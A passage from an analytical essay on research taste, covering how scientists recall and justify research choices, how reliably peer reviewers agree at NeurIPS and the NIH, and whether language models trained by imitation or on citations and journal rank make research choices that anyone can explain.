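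Much of the reasoning followed unexpected results. In four meetings of one laboratory, 18 of 70 experimental conditions gave unexpected results, 22 gave expected results and the rest tested no prediction. The unexpected results led to 176 exchanges, compared with 23 for the expected ones. The scientists also did much of their reasoning together. At one meeting a researcher drew 11 general conclusions from his data, and his colleagues limited, extended, replaced or discarded seven of them. In that laboratory, 30% of the inferences involved more than one person. A scientist asked to explain such a conclusion would have to remember other people's contributions as well as her own.

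When Dunbar interviewed scientists after their meetings, they rarely recalled the analogies they had used. In the most detailed case, a researcher presented an odd result: immune cells that cause disease in the heart and immune cells that cause disease in the joints had both turned up in both places. During the meeting, the group worked out that one mechanism must let the cells into an organ and another must start the disease. One week, one month, three months and nine months later, Dunbar asked the researcher how the discovery had happened. He never mentioned the analogies or that the others had done part of the reasoning.

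This was one researcher, and Dunbar doesn't count what the others forgot. He describes what was missing from the man's answers but not what the man said instead, so the case is evidence of forgetting more than of confabulation. It also suggests how a discovery might come to be described as an accident. Times Higher Education reported that Dunbar told a conference that scientists very commonly attribute discoveries to chance, and that he had found some truth in this but also a large myth.

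The tapes are less informative about problem choice itself. Dunbar concluded that these scientists stood out because they chose difficult topics and took risks, while running safer experiments alongside. However, he had no ordinary laboratories to compare them with, and most of the projects had been chosen before he began recording. The scientists did give reasons for smaller choices at the meetings. One explained why the Ebola virus was better suited than herpes to studying a particular question. The researcher with the puzzling immune cells worked on hamsters because his laboratory already used them and had facilities that few others could match. A story about a flash of insight would probably leave out these practical reasons, though they help explain why he took that route.

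### Evidence for oneself, personality for rivals

Even a scientist with a good memory may describe the same work differently to different listeners. In *Opening Pandora's Box*, the sociologists Gilbert and Mulkay studied biochemists who worked on how cells make the energy-storing molecule ATP. They identified two ways of talking, or "repertoires". In the empiricist repertoire, beliefs follow from experimental evidence and the scientist is hardly mentioned. In the contingent repertoire, beliefs also depend on factors such as personality, training, loyalty and prior commitments.

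Gilbert and Mulkay's chapter *Contexts of scientific discourse* compares papers with interviews. In his paper, a biochemist they call Leman presented the older view as a long-held assumption and the newer one, which he favoured, as the result of recent experiments. In the interview he recalled the head of his laboratory pulling him out of a seminar to explain the new idea in about 30 seconds. Leman was ready to accept it because he had in mind a dozen or more published findings that nobody could explain. The paper leaves out the excitement in the seminar room, but he still took up the idea because of evidence.

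The second comparison is more troubling for anyone who wants to learn research taste from papers. Another biochemist, whom Gilbert and Mulkay call Spender, introduced his work as a new method that confirmed an accepted value for the number of protons that cells move across a membrane. In conversation he said that critics had doubted the earlier figures and even whether the protons moved at all. A new method is worth much more when people dispute the old one, but readers of his introduction would not have learned of the dispute. Gilbert and Mulkay drew these comparisons from only two interviews and one paper by each man, and say that establishing the pattern would take many more.

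In another chapter, *Accounting for error*, Gilbert and Mulkay examine how the biochemists explained mistakes. Speakers attributed their own theories to the evidence and their rivals' theories to stubbornness, vested interests or a failure to understand. One said that having no reputation at stake had made it easy to follow the evidence. Another dismissed a colleague's disbelief partly by saying "It was America anyway." Supporters and opponents of the same theory talked this way, so at least some of them were explaining their own beliefs too generously. Gilbert and Mulkay tentatively propose that scientists arrange their accounts of the past to justify their current position. They do not treat the interviews as a true account of what the papers left out, because the speakers were making a case there too.

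The microbiologist may do the same. She will probably say that she backed the relapse proposal because it would benefit patients and that a colleague backed the imaging proposal because he likes gadgets. She may give a more balanced account of a project she now regrets supporting, since she no longer has to defend it.

### Where the idea came from and why it was worth pursuing

These cases cannot show how often scientists are wrong about themselves. Historians study Darwin and Kekulé because their discoveries were great, and return to Millikan because somebody noticed a discrepancy. There is less reason to write an article about a memory that agrees with the notebook. Nearly all the cases are also successes. Few people ask a scientist why she spent five years on a question that led nowhere, though her answer would reveal as much about her taste. Dunbar avoided choosing projects by their results,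 but he chose laboratories by their reputations. Holmes judged scientists' memories favourably, but his evidence came from scientists who trusted him and had records he could check.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Suppose the microbiologist is now planning her own relapse study and says the idea came to her on a hospital visit, but her emails show that a student had suggested it the week before. She has wronged the student, but she may still be right that she pursued the study for its benefit to patients. Suppose instead the emails show that she turned down two studies of greater benefit because she lacked the samples, and chose this one because the samples were already in her freezer. Benefit to patients is still a good reason to do the study, but it did not decide her choice, and a colleague who relied on her explanation would predict her next project badly.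 The question about Kekulé's snake is of the first kind, and those about Krebs's ornithine and Spender's missing critics are of the second.

A scientist's reasons for pursuing an idea are often easier to test than stories about its origin, because the reasons should apply to other choices as well. If Krebs tested whatever was available, price and availability should explain much of his choice of other experiments in the notebook. Holmes reasoned this way when he looked up the cost of ornithine, though he relied heavily on a single purchase. With a hundred comparable choices, he could have estimated how much weight Krebs gave to cost and to his theories about nitrogen. Notebooks seldom allow this, because they record few of the experiments a scientist considered and dropped.

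## How scientists judge proposals, and what their stated reasons explain

Peer review provides the comparable choices that notebooks lack. Funders and conferences ask scientists to judge thousands of submissions on a common scale, usually assign several reviewers to each, and sometimes request a separate score for each criterion. Judging grant applications is closest to using research taste, because reviewers assess the work before anyone has done it. Reviewers of finished papers know the results but must still judge how much they matter.

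### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers agree only slightly more often than chance would produce. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, which means that about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between manuscripts and the rest from reviewers and chance. The mean Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.17.

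Agreement on grants is no better. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer. Averaging several reviewers' scores improves reliability, but the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, by contrast, reports very high agreement on applications to a European Union research programme, and suggests that the applications' high quality may be part of the reason.

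Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The two groups work differently, so expertise may not be the cause, but *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* also found slightly larger gaps between the scores of more expert reviewers. If taste were a skill that led experts to the same right answer, we would expect more expert reviewers to agree more.

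NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two independent committees review the same papers. In 2014, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). In 2021, they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

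Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. They found that review scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Accept and reject decisions, however, do not show a special ability to spot bad work. When two committees judged the same papers in 2021, a paper rejected by one had a 15% chance of acceptance by the other, while a paper accepted by one had a 51% chance of rejection. Random decisions would have produced 23% and 77%, because most papers are rejected. Both actual figures were about a third lower.

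The two committees mostly disagreed about which papers were the very best. One picked 29 papers for talks or other special presentations and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The organisers considered breadth of interest as well as merit when making these choices, which may have made them more subjective.

### What disagreement implies for explanation

Two people can disagree even when each one's taste is explicable. A reviewer who actually used the weights the microbiologist claims to use would recommend the imaging proposal over her relapse proposal. The two would disagree about every similar pair, yet three numbers would be enough to explain each one's choices. Agreement also doesn't guarantee an explanation or good judgment. Expert chick sexers agree on almost every bird, but many cannot say how they decide. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that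 both accepted papers by counting their references would be consistent but wrong.

Low agreement does limit how much a field's shared standards can explain. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score that a reviewer gave a paper as the sum of three parts:

*score* = *f* + *b* + *ε*

Here *f* is the paper's quality as reviewers in general see it, *b* is how generous this reviewer is with every paper, and *ε* is this reviewer's particular opinion of this paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for *f*, 0.24 for *b* and 1.27 for *ε*. After the model corrects for generosity, about half the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers do not share.

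Suppose the microbiologist's colleague knew exactly what the average reviewer would think of every paper. If she reviewed as these reviewers did, his forecasts would correlate with her corrected scores at the square root of a half, about 0.71. Half the variation in those scores would remain unexplained unless he learned something about her.

That personal half may not all be taste. Hesselberg and colleagues use a classification from Kahneman and two co-authors that separates a reviewer's general severity from pattern noise and occasion noise. Pattern noise is a reviewer's lasting reaction to a certain kind of proposal, such as a fondness for clinical studies. Occasion noise is the day-to-day inconsistency that Goldberg blamed on boredom, fatigue and distraction. An explanation can cover pattern noise, but nothing in the proposal explains occasion noise. The *ε* in Cortes and Lawrence's formula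 combines the two, because each reviewer scored each paper only once. A funder could separate them by giving some reviewers the same application again a year later.

Even people who know the work well disagree about it. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked authors to rank their own submissions, and co-authors disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers roughly a third of the time.

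### Scores for each reason at the NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, has asked reviewers to score their reasons separately. Each reviewer gave an application a score from 1 (best) to 9 on five criteria, then an overall score for its likely impact. The NIH let reviewers weigh the criteria as they saw fit, and researchers could estimate those weights from the scores.

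Two studies estimated how much the overall score changes when one criterion score changes by a point and the others stay the same. *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) covered 71,651 applications from 2010 to 2013. It averaged the reviewers' scores for each application, which could hide differences between reviewers. *NIH peer review* (Erosheva, Grant and colleagues, 2020) used 7,471 individual reviews, with scores given before any discussion.

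| Criterion | What reviewers judge | Eblen and colleagues (overall score from 10 to 90) | Erosheva and colleagues (overall score from 1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | methods and plan | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| Significance | importance of the problem | 3.4 | 0.26 |
| Innovation | novelty | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| Investigators | the applicants | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Environment | institution and facilities | -0.2 | 0.02 |

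The order is the same in both, and Approach counts for more than twice as much as Significance. Suppose NIH reviewers gave the relapse proposal 2 for Significance and 5 for Approach, and gave the imaging proposal 5 and 2. If all their other scores were equal, the individual weights predict that the imaging proposal would win by about one point (3 × 0.60 minus 3 × 0.26). The microbiologist cares most about importance, which would be unusual for an NIH reviewer.

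In Eblen and colleagues' data, the criterion scores explained 74.8% of the variation in overall scores. Adding the applicant's career stage, institution, race and many other facts raised this only to 75.7%. For individual reviewers, the criterion scores reduced the typical unexplained difference from 1.28 points to 0.56. These figures describe the five-criterion form. *What ails the NIH peer review study sections* (Marian, 2023) reports an NIH proposal to score just two factors, one covering importance and the other covering rigour and feasibility.

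The reasons closely fit the verdict, but reviewers may have reached the verdict first. Scores on the criteria correlated with one another at 0.55 to 0.75. This could be because reviewers based them all on one general impression, or because strong applications tend to be strong in every respect. Erosheva and colleagues do not assume that reviewers score the criteria before reaching an overall view.

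Even if reviewers do start from the criteria, the weights explain only how they combine the criterion scores. Erosheva and colleagues compared applications from Black and white scientists, matched on career stage, field, type of degree and several other characteristics. Black applicants' overall scores were 0.47 points worse on average. Adjusting for the criterion scores shrank the gap to 0.01 points. Reviewers combined the criteria in nearly the same way for both groups, and almost all of the difference was already present in the criterion scores.

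A reviewer who said she had marked an application down for its Approach could therefore be accurately explaining her overall score without explaining why she scored the Approach as she did. Erosheva and colleagues list several possible reasons for the gap, including racial bias, differences in publication records and applicants' choice of topics that reviewers rate as less important. Their data don't show which of these reasons is correct. Kuhn identified the same difficulty when he wrote that scientists share values but apply them differently.

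### Whether discussion changes a verdict

For the TASTE benchmark, Baig and colleagues had AI safety researchers judge research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference matched that of someone in the other pair an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the discussion, preferences the researcher held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time.

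Comparing each researcher with the other pair makes the result more informative, because people can reach agreement by compromise only with those they talk to. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes earlier studies in which discussion reduced disagreement within grant panels without making the final score more reliable.

The 15-point rise still cannot be credited to discussion alone, because the second figure also leaves out preferences that researchers held with less confidence. People are probably most confident about easy comparisons, where outsiders would have agreed with them anyway. Discussion can also change people's confidence, so which preferences are left out depends partly on the discussion itself. Comparing only confident preferences from before and after the discussion would not fully solve this, since they might concern different proposals.

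The final benchmark is even more selective, as Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the two proposals' overall scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimated human agreement at 77% by taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen member of the other discussion pair. On the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures overstate how predictable a typical choice is, because they come from fairly clear cases.

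The best model's 60% accuracy is uncertain by about ten points either way. The same model got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question it was written for. If that is the cause, many of the model's mistakes can be explained in one short sentence.

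The discussions also provide partial evidence on the correction test. In the transcripts, some disagreements turned out to rest on a misreading of the proposal. A researcher passes the test if she drops a criticism and changes her score accordingly when a colleague points to the passage she missed. Other disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and pointing to the text could not settle those. The evidence is only partial because a full test would require someone to deliberately raise a bad objection, and nobody did.

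Reviewers seem harder to persuade once they have reached a decision. After the 2021 NeurIPS decisions, the organisers showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews of the 203 papers on which the two had disagreed, and received responses on only 99. In 48% of responses, chairs said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they said the other committee had been right. Some of the other committees had found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, but the chairs who stood by their decisions may often have been right.

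NIH reviewers sometimes changed their verdict on a proposal without changing their recorded reasons. The NIH asks reviewers who change their overall score after a panel discussion to update their criterion scores too. Erosheva and colleagues found that only 43% of these reviewers recorded a corresponding change. The researchers do not know why, and some reviewers may just not have bothered to update the scores. But in the other cases, an applicant would read reasons for a verdict that the reviewer no longer held.

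### One scientist's taste from fifteen choices

Most of these studies describe reviewers in general, but Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to model individuals in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of proposals. The system learned from the first 15 comparisons and had to predict the other 10. A language model scored every proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores were the same for all seven researchers, so any difference in their predicted choices had to come from how each researcher used the scores.

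To compare proposals A and B, the system calculates

*U* = *w* · *x* + Σ *α*ᵣ (*a*ᵣ(A) − *a*ᵣ(B))

and predicts A if *U* is positive. The first term is a weighted sum: *x* lists A's lead over B on each criterion, and *w* holds the weights. The second adds up the conditional rules. For each rule *r*, *a*ᵣ measures how far the rule applies to a proposal, and *α*ᵣ is how much the rule counts.

The microbiologist's choice shows why rules might matter. The relapse proposal scores 6 points lower than the imaging proposal on novelty, 4 points higher on importance and the same on feasibility. Her fitted weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 therefore give *U* = −0.6 + 2.8 + 0 = 2.2, which favours the relapse proposal. Suppose she also takes 3 points off any clinical study whose applicants haven't yet collected their samples. If the relapse team hasn't, *U* falls to −0.8 and she prefers the imaging proposal.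 Weights alone couldn't represent this rule, because she would still prefer the relapse proposal if it had the same three scores and the team had its samples.

Fan and colleagues' system began with general weights and rules fitted to the preferences of a panel of language models that had seen how the research turned out. It then adjusted the weights to each researcher's 15 choices and added personal rules where the adjusted weights kept predicting wrongly. It kept a rule only if the rule improved predictions of choices it had set aside.

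Each method's score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to choices the researcher was confident about. A prediction counts only if it stays right when the two proposals swap places. The formula's general starting weights scored 0.680 on the seven researchers. Adjusting the weights to each person gave 0.679, and adding personal rules gave 0.693. A language model given the 15 choices and asked directly for the next one scored 0.479, though a model asked this way, unlike the formula, can contradict itself when the order changes.

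Personal rules raised the score only from 0.679 to 0.693, which is about one more correct prediction out of 70. Better evidence for the rules comes from two researchers who made opposite choices on the same pairs, where the full formula recovered more of their choices than adjusted weights did. With a smaller language model, learning from the 15 choices raised the score from 0.538 to 0.613, so personal information can help more when the general model is weaker.

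Fifteen choices may be too few to show how much individual taste differs from general taste, so the small gain does not show that the two are similar. Fan and colleagues also created 50 simulated researchers whose preferences came from preset trade-offs between the criteria. Even for them, adjusting the weights raised the score only from 0.592 to 0.606. The six criteria may also be incomplete. None corresponds closely to Approach, the criterion that counts most at the NIH, so a researcher who cares whether the work is well planned would look inconsistent.

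### How much an outsider could reconstruct

If a reviewer tells a colleague how she scored an application on each criterion, he can predict her overall score to within about half a point out of nine, using the weights that NIH reviewers in general give the criteria. But she has already done most of the judging by the time she has scored the criteria. If he has only the application, about half of the variation in her scores would remain unexplained even if he knew exactly what reviewers in general think. Fifteen of her past choices might help him a little, and a hundred might help him much more, but Fan and colleagues did not collect that many.

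He would mostly not know how she gets from the text of an application to a score for its Approach or its importance. Her reasons might tell him. For example, "They already have the samples" could explain a good score for Approach and help him forecast the next one. None of these studies tested this. The NIH collects written critiques with its scores, but Eblen and colleagues and Erosheva and colleagues analysed only the numbers, and Fan and colleagues learned from choices and stated confidence. A prediction test could give one colleague a reviewer's past scores and another the same scores with her critiques. The difference in the accuracy of their forecasts would measure how much her critiques add to her scores.

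## What imitation and outcome training each leave unexplained

Anyone can read the weights and rules in the formula that Fan and colleagues fitted to their seven researchers. A developer who fine-tunes a language model on research choices gets only small changes to billions of unlabelled numbers. People who prefer imitation can reply that the developer doesn't need a list of weights and rules, because the scientist whose choices the model copies can explain them.

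### The case for copying

In an essay on automating AI safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how the work was produced. A reader who can't check the equations in a physics textbook, for example, can still find out who wrote it. Carlsmith thinks evidence about the process matters more as the work becomes harder to judge directly. He adds that people often have good evidence that a human researcher is trying to do good research rather than please her evaluators, and that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI system.

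Nobody can check a research choice against its result when the choice is made, so the process is most of what people can examine. Carlsmith's distinction and the reasons OpenAI and Ought give for supervising process together provide most of an argument for imitation-trained taste. The full argument below is a reconstruction.

1. Results take years to arrive, so anyone who must judge a research choice now has to judge how the scientist made it.
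2. Her colleagues can find this out, because they know her training and can ask for her reasons.
3. A model that learns to make her choices makes them for her reasons.
4. So her colleagues can explain the model's choices by explaining hers.
5. A model that learns from outcomes keeps any pattern that predicts them, even one that no person has ever used, so nobody's reasons explain its choices.

Premise 2 is only partly true, because a scientist may report her weights correctly and still not know what made her score a proposal as she did. Carlsmith's evidence also concerns motives, and the microbiologist's colleagues may be sure she means well without knowing why she gave the relapse proposal 8 for importance.

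### What a copy inherits

Premise 3 is the weakest, because training only on the microbiologist's choices adjusts the model the same way whatever she was thinking when she made them.

Suppose she always picks the more important project, and her record contains 1,000 pairs. In 900 of them, the more important project is also the only one whose abstract mentions patients. A model that picks the abstract mentioning patients will match her in all 900. Her colleague, who knows that she goes by importance, will wrongly conclude that the model does too. He may discover his mistake only when the model prefers a trivial survey of patients' diets to a study of how bacteria go dormant, which could lead to several new drugs. Further training might correct the model, but only if the other 100 pairs contain enough information to teach it something better.

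Premise 5 therefore also applies to models trained to imitate a scientist. Imitation training keeps any pattern that predicts the scientist's choices, whether or not she uses it. If the copied taste is understandable, something other than her choices must make it so.

The text on which the model first trained includes reviews, essays and advice to students in which scientists explain why research matters. A model trained to imitate the microbiologist may well have learned something like her idea of importance from this text, and may choose by it. An outcome-trained model usually starts from the same text, so this is not an advantage of imitation. A developer could add the microbiologist's written comments to the fine-tuning data, and the model would then write a similar comment before each choice. Finding out whether the comment describes what determined the choice would take a separate test,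 as it does with people.

The other source is the microbiologist herself, and here imitation does have an advantage. Suppose the copy agrees with her on 80% of new pairs. On the remaining 20% she can't explain its choice, but she knows immediately that it is wrong, because her own choice is the standard. When a model trained on experimental results disagrees with her, it may have made a mistake or picked up something she missed, and nobody can tell which until the results arrive. But imitation also limits the model, which can improve on her mainly by being more consistent, as Goldberg's copies of the clinical psychologists were.

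### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues trained a model, Scientific Judge, on outcomes. It writes a reasoned comparison of two papers before predicting which has more citations.

They started from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, since the gap of 8 is 40% of 20, but a pair with 100 and 80 does not. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% from physics.

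The model gets the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and must pick the one with more citations, writing its reasoning first and then the letter A or B. It produces eight answers for each pair. An answer scores 1 if the letter is right and 0 otherwise, and the program then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The program makes the full text of the positive answers, including the reasoning, more probable, and the full text of the negative ones less probable. A penalty keeps the model's writing from drifting far from how it wrote before.

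If the model wrote a foolish comparison and then the right letter, the program would reinforce the foolish comparison too. The comparisons may stay sensible partly because of the penalty. If so, their form comes from the model's earlier training on human writing.

Training improved the 30-billion-parameter version from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs with large differences in citations. GPT-5.4, a much more general model without this training, got 81.6%. Tong and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the model chose the correct paper in both orders of presentation, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first paper would score 0. The trained judge did as well on papers from 2025, at 83.1%. It also identified the better-reviewed of two conference submissions in 88.5% of pairs, although each pair matched a submission from the top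 tenth of scores with one from the bottom tenth.

The model's comparisons are easy to follow. In one, it chose Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 over a paper on a program for extracting information from text, which had appeared three days apart. It called the second a clear technical innovation but preferred the Gemini report for its "brand power, scope, and immediate impact". In another, it described a paper on formally verified learning as rigorous and valuable but too specialised, and picked a report on a large language model on the grounds that papers claiming record scores collect citations faster.

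These are reasons to expect attention, as the instructions required. A scientist who chose a project for its brand power would probably not admit it, and a model trained to write like reviewers might also leave it out. The outcome-trained judge's explanation does mention the brand, but that doesn't make the explanation accurate. One could test whether the brand mattered by deleting the name Gemini from the abstract and seeing whether the verdict changes.

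Tong and colleagues assembled 541 pairs of papers, each pair by the same computer scientist and from the same quarter and subfield, so the author's reputation could not distinguish them. Training still raised the accuracy of two versions of the model by between 8 and 12 points on these pairs, compared with 13 and 19 points on the main test. This suggests that the judge learned something besides authors' reputations, but the result doesn't identify what.

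Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. The judge compared each idea with the others in its group, and the reward was the share of comparisons the idea won. The Thinker never received the judge's words, so whatever the comparisons were worth as explanations was lost at this stage. Nobody tried out the Thinker's ideas. Three other language models, which had also been asked to predict citations, compared them with ideas from its untrained version, and the majority preferred the Thinker's in 81.5% of test cases.

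### Models trained on journal rank

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* used a different reception signal and compared the results with human judgment. The researchers sorted the journals of eight social sciences into four tiers, from exceptional to limited. A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that gave the question, approach and claimed contribution but not the results, authors or journal. The researchers fine-tuned several models to predict the tier from the pitch. In management, the field they studied most closely, the training set had 4,479 pitches, each labelled with one word.

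They tested the models on 120 newer management pitches, 30 from each tier, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also gave the same pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight, and to 174 junior researchers.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members | 41.6% (of the 89 pitches without a tie) |
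| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% (of the 103 pitches without a tie) |
| Model trained by reinforcement to reason in words | 40.3% |
| Editors and board members individually | 36.2% |
| Eleven general models, average | 31.1% |

The editors barely agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, was 0.047. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.307, so the editors shared a rough sense of which pitches were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. Neither their confidence nor their familiarity with the topic predicted whether they were right. The fine-tuned models agreed with one another much more, at a kappa of 0.50 to 0.60.

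This comparison is less damaging to the editors than it looks. The majority vote on each pitch combined only about three editors' ratings. Unlike the editors, the models had been trained on thousands of examples of how this scheme divides the journals. The editors also had to guess where an article had appeared without seeing its results, which journals see when they decide whether to publish.

Another of the study's tests suggests that the models' main difficulty was knowing where to draw the lines between tiers, and that fine-tuning taught them a good deal about this as well as some taste. When models only had to say which of two pitches came from the higher tier, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right on 84.3% of 300 pairs. The same model without fine-tuning got 76.0%, and three general models got between 74.0% and 78.7%. These general models had all been close to chance when sorting pitches into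 the four tiers. They could mostly rank pitches, but they graded too generously, and six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier.

The researchers interpret their result with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, arguing that the fine-tuned models recovered what committees jointly know and no reviewer can articulate. But the survey asked the editors only for ratings, not reasons, so it didn't test what they could articulate. The results still limit how far editors' reasons could explain the models' verdicts. On 69 of the 89 pitches (77.5%), the editors' majority or a pair of fine-tuned models was right. The majority was right on 37, so the models were right on 32 where the majority was wrong. The majority's reasons for its verdicts on those 32, however good, would not explain why the models reached different ones.

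Experiments can partly show what the models relied on instead. When the researchers cut the pitches to between 40 and 60 words, the smallest commercial model, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while the larger GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. The small model may have depended on the wording of the full pitch, or it may have handled the unfamiliar format badly. The models may also have used a pitch's subject as a cue. The lowest tier includes journals that mainly belong to a different field, such as tourism journals classed under sociology, so a model could learn to rank pitches about hotels low without learning anything about merit. The researchers ran separate checks without such journals. A pattern like this would be easy to put into words, but few editors would accept it as taste.

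A model trained only on articles from 2015 to 2020 was right on 46.7% of the new pitches and put about 50% too many in the top tier. The researchers attribute this error to rising standards, since journals now receive more submissions and accept a smaller share.

### Reasoning in words

The fine-tuned models were accurate but wrote only one word, while the model that wrote out its reasoning reached 40.3%. The researchers suggest that this kind of judgment is easier to convey through examples than through verbal reasoning, and they cite Wilson and Schooler's finding that analysing reasons can worsen people's choices. If they are right, a developer might have to choose between an accurate judge and one that explains itself.

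The comparison can't establish this, because the two kinds of model also differed in training method. The fine-tuned models were trained to make the correct tier for each pitch more probable. The reasoning models wrote an argument and a tier, and their reward took the order of the tiers into account and required the tier to match the one the argument pointed to. The two kinds of model also started from different base models. The researchers averaged the reasoning models' accuracy over eight sampled answers, but used only the single most probable word from each fine-tuned model. Any of these differences might account for some of the gap.

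A better-controlled comparison tested one model, GPT-5.5, with and without extended reasoning on 1,520 pitches from all eight fields. The model scored 31.2% with reasoning and 32.3% without. Both scores are so close to chance that the model showed little ability for reasoning to improve or harm.

The researchers also report that the reasoning model did nearly as well as the fine-tuned ones when its argument and its tier agreed, and very badly when they conflicted. Agreement may simply be more common on easy pitches. But the result suggests that readers have reason to distrust a verdict when the argument points to a different tier, a simple check that is possible only if the model writes an argument.

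Tong and colleagues' judge writes a full comparison before every verdict and matches or beats much larger general models, so a model can reason in words and still be accurate. Tong and colleagues did not fine-tune a version that answers without reasoning, so we don't know how much the written comparison helps or hurts accuracy.

### Whose reasons are behind the label

A model trained on journal rank or citations is trained on outcomes, but it also learns to copy people's verdicts. It therefore falls between a model that imitates the microbiologist and one trained on measured results.

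| Training signal | What the label records | Who could explain the label |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist's choice | Which proposal she preferred | The scientist |
| Journal rank | A few reviewers' and editors' decision, and experts' ranking of the journal | Those reviewers and editors, and the experts |
| Citations | Many authors' separate decisions to mention a paper | Each author for one citation, nobody for the total |
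| Experimental result | Which method scored higher, or whether relapsing patients carried more persisters | Nobody decided it, though a scientist may be able to explain why it happened |

The number of people with a reason for any particular label falls gradually down the table. Journal rank is near the top. An article appears in a leading journal because three or four people thought it belonged there, and they usually wrote reports saying why. A developer could in principle add those reports to the training data. Citations are further down because one author may cite the relapse study to build on it and another to criticise its statistics, and the label counts both the same way.

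One advantage of the bottom row is that when the model picks a method that later performs better, an engineer can sometimes work out why it did. That explains why the choice was good, even if it doesn't explain why the model made it. Citation counts give the engineer less to investigate, because a paper may be cited more for reasons unrelated to its content.

Imitation also becomes harder to explain when a developer pools many people's choices. A model fine-tuned on ratings from all 48 editors would learn a blend of their standards, even though the editors hardly agree with one another. Nobody could be asked to explain that blend, just as nobody can be asked to explain a citation total. The argument for imitation therefore works best for a model of one scientist, but one scientist rarely makes enough recorded choices to train a model.

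### Models compared with scientists

How much this matters depends partly on how often models and scientists choose differently, because a scientist's reasons can't explain a choice she wouldn't have made. In recent comparisons, the rate of disagreement varies across parts of research taste.

Zhong and colleagues tested the taste of general models without special training. They gave the models the literature of four areas of computing research up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared the proposals with papers that scientists in those areas published between January and August 2026. One measure was the overlap in citations. If two papers each cite 40 works and share 10, they cite 70 different works between them, so the overlap is 10/70, or 14%. The other measure compared ideas under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and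 research plan. Rarer matches counted for more. If half of the human papers share their problem with another paper, a match on the problem counts 1, and if one in eight shares its research plan, a match on the plan counts 3.

For a human baseline, Zhong and colleagues measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, the models reached about 26% of that baseline on citations and 18% on ideas. Making the group of proposals up to 17 times larger did not close the gap.

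As Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, scientists in 2026 also knew things that were missing from the frozen literature. But models that may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training matched fewer human ideas than models that could not have, so missing information is unlikely to be the whole cause. The models' unusual proposals also did not look like overlooked opportunities, because experts who did not know which documents came from models gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that no human paper resembled.

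The results by heading are more informative than the totals, because the models' proposals matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and research plans. The models had learned from human text the reasons scientists give for working on something, but attached those reasons to plans that scientists did not pursue. For example, a model can give the microbiologist's reason, that the result would change how doctors treat an infection, for a study she would never run. This counts against relying on training text to make a model's taste legible.

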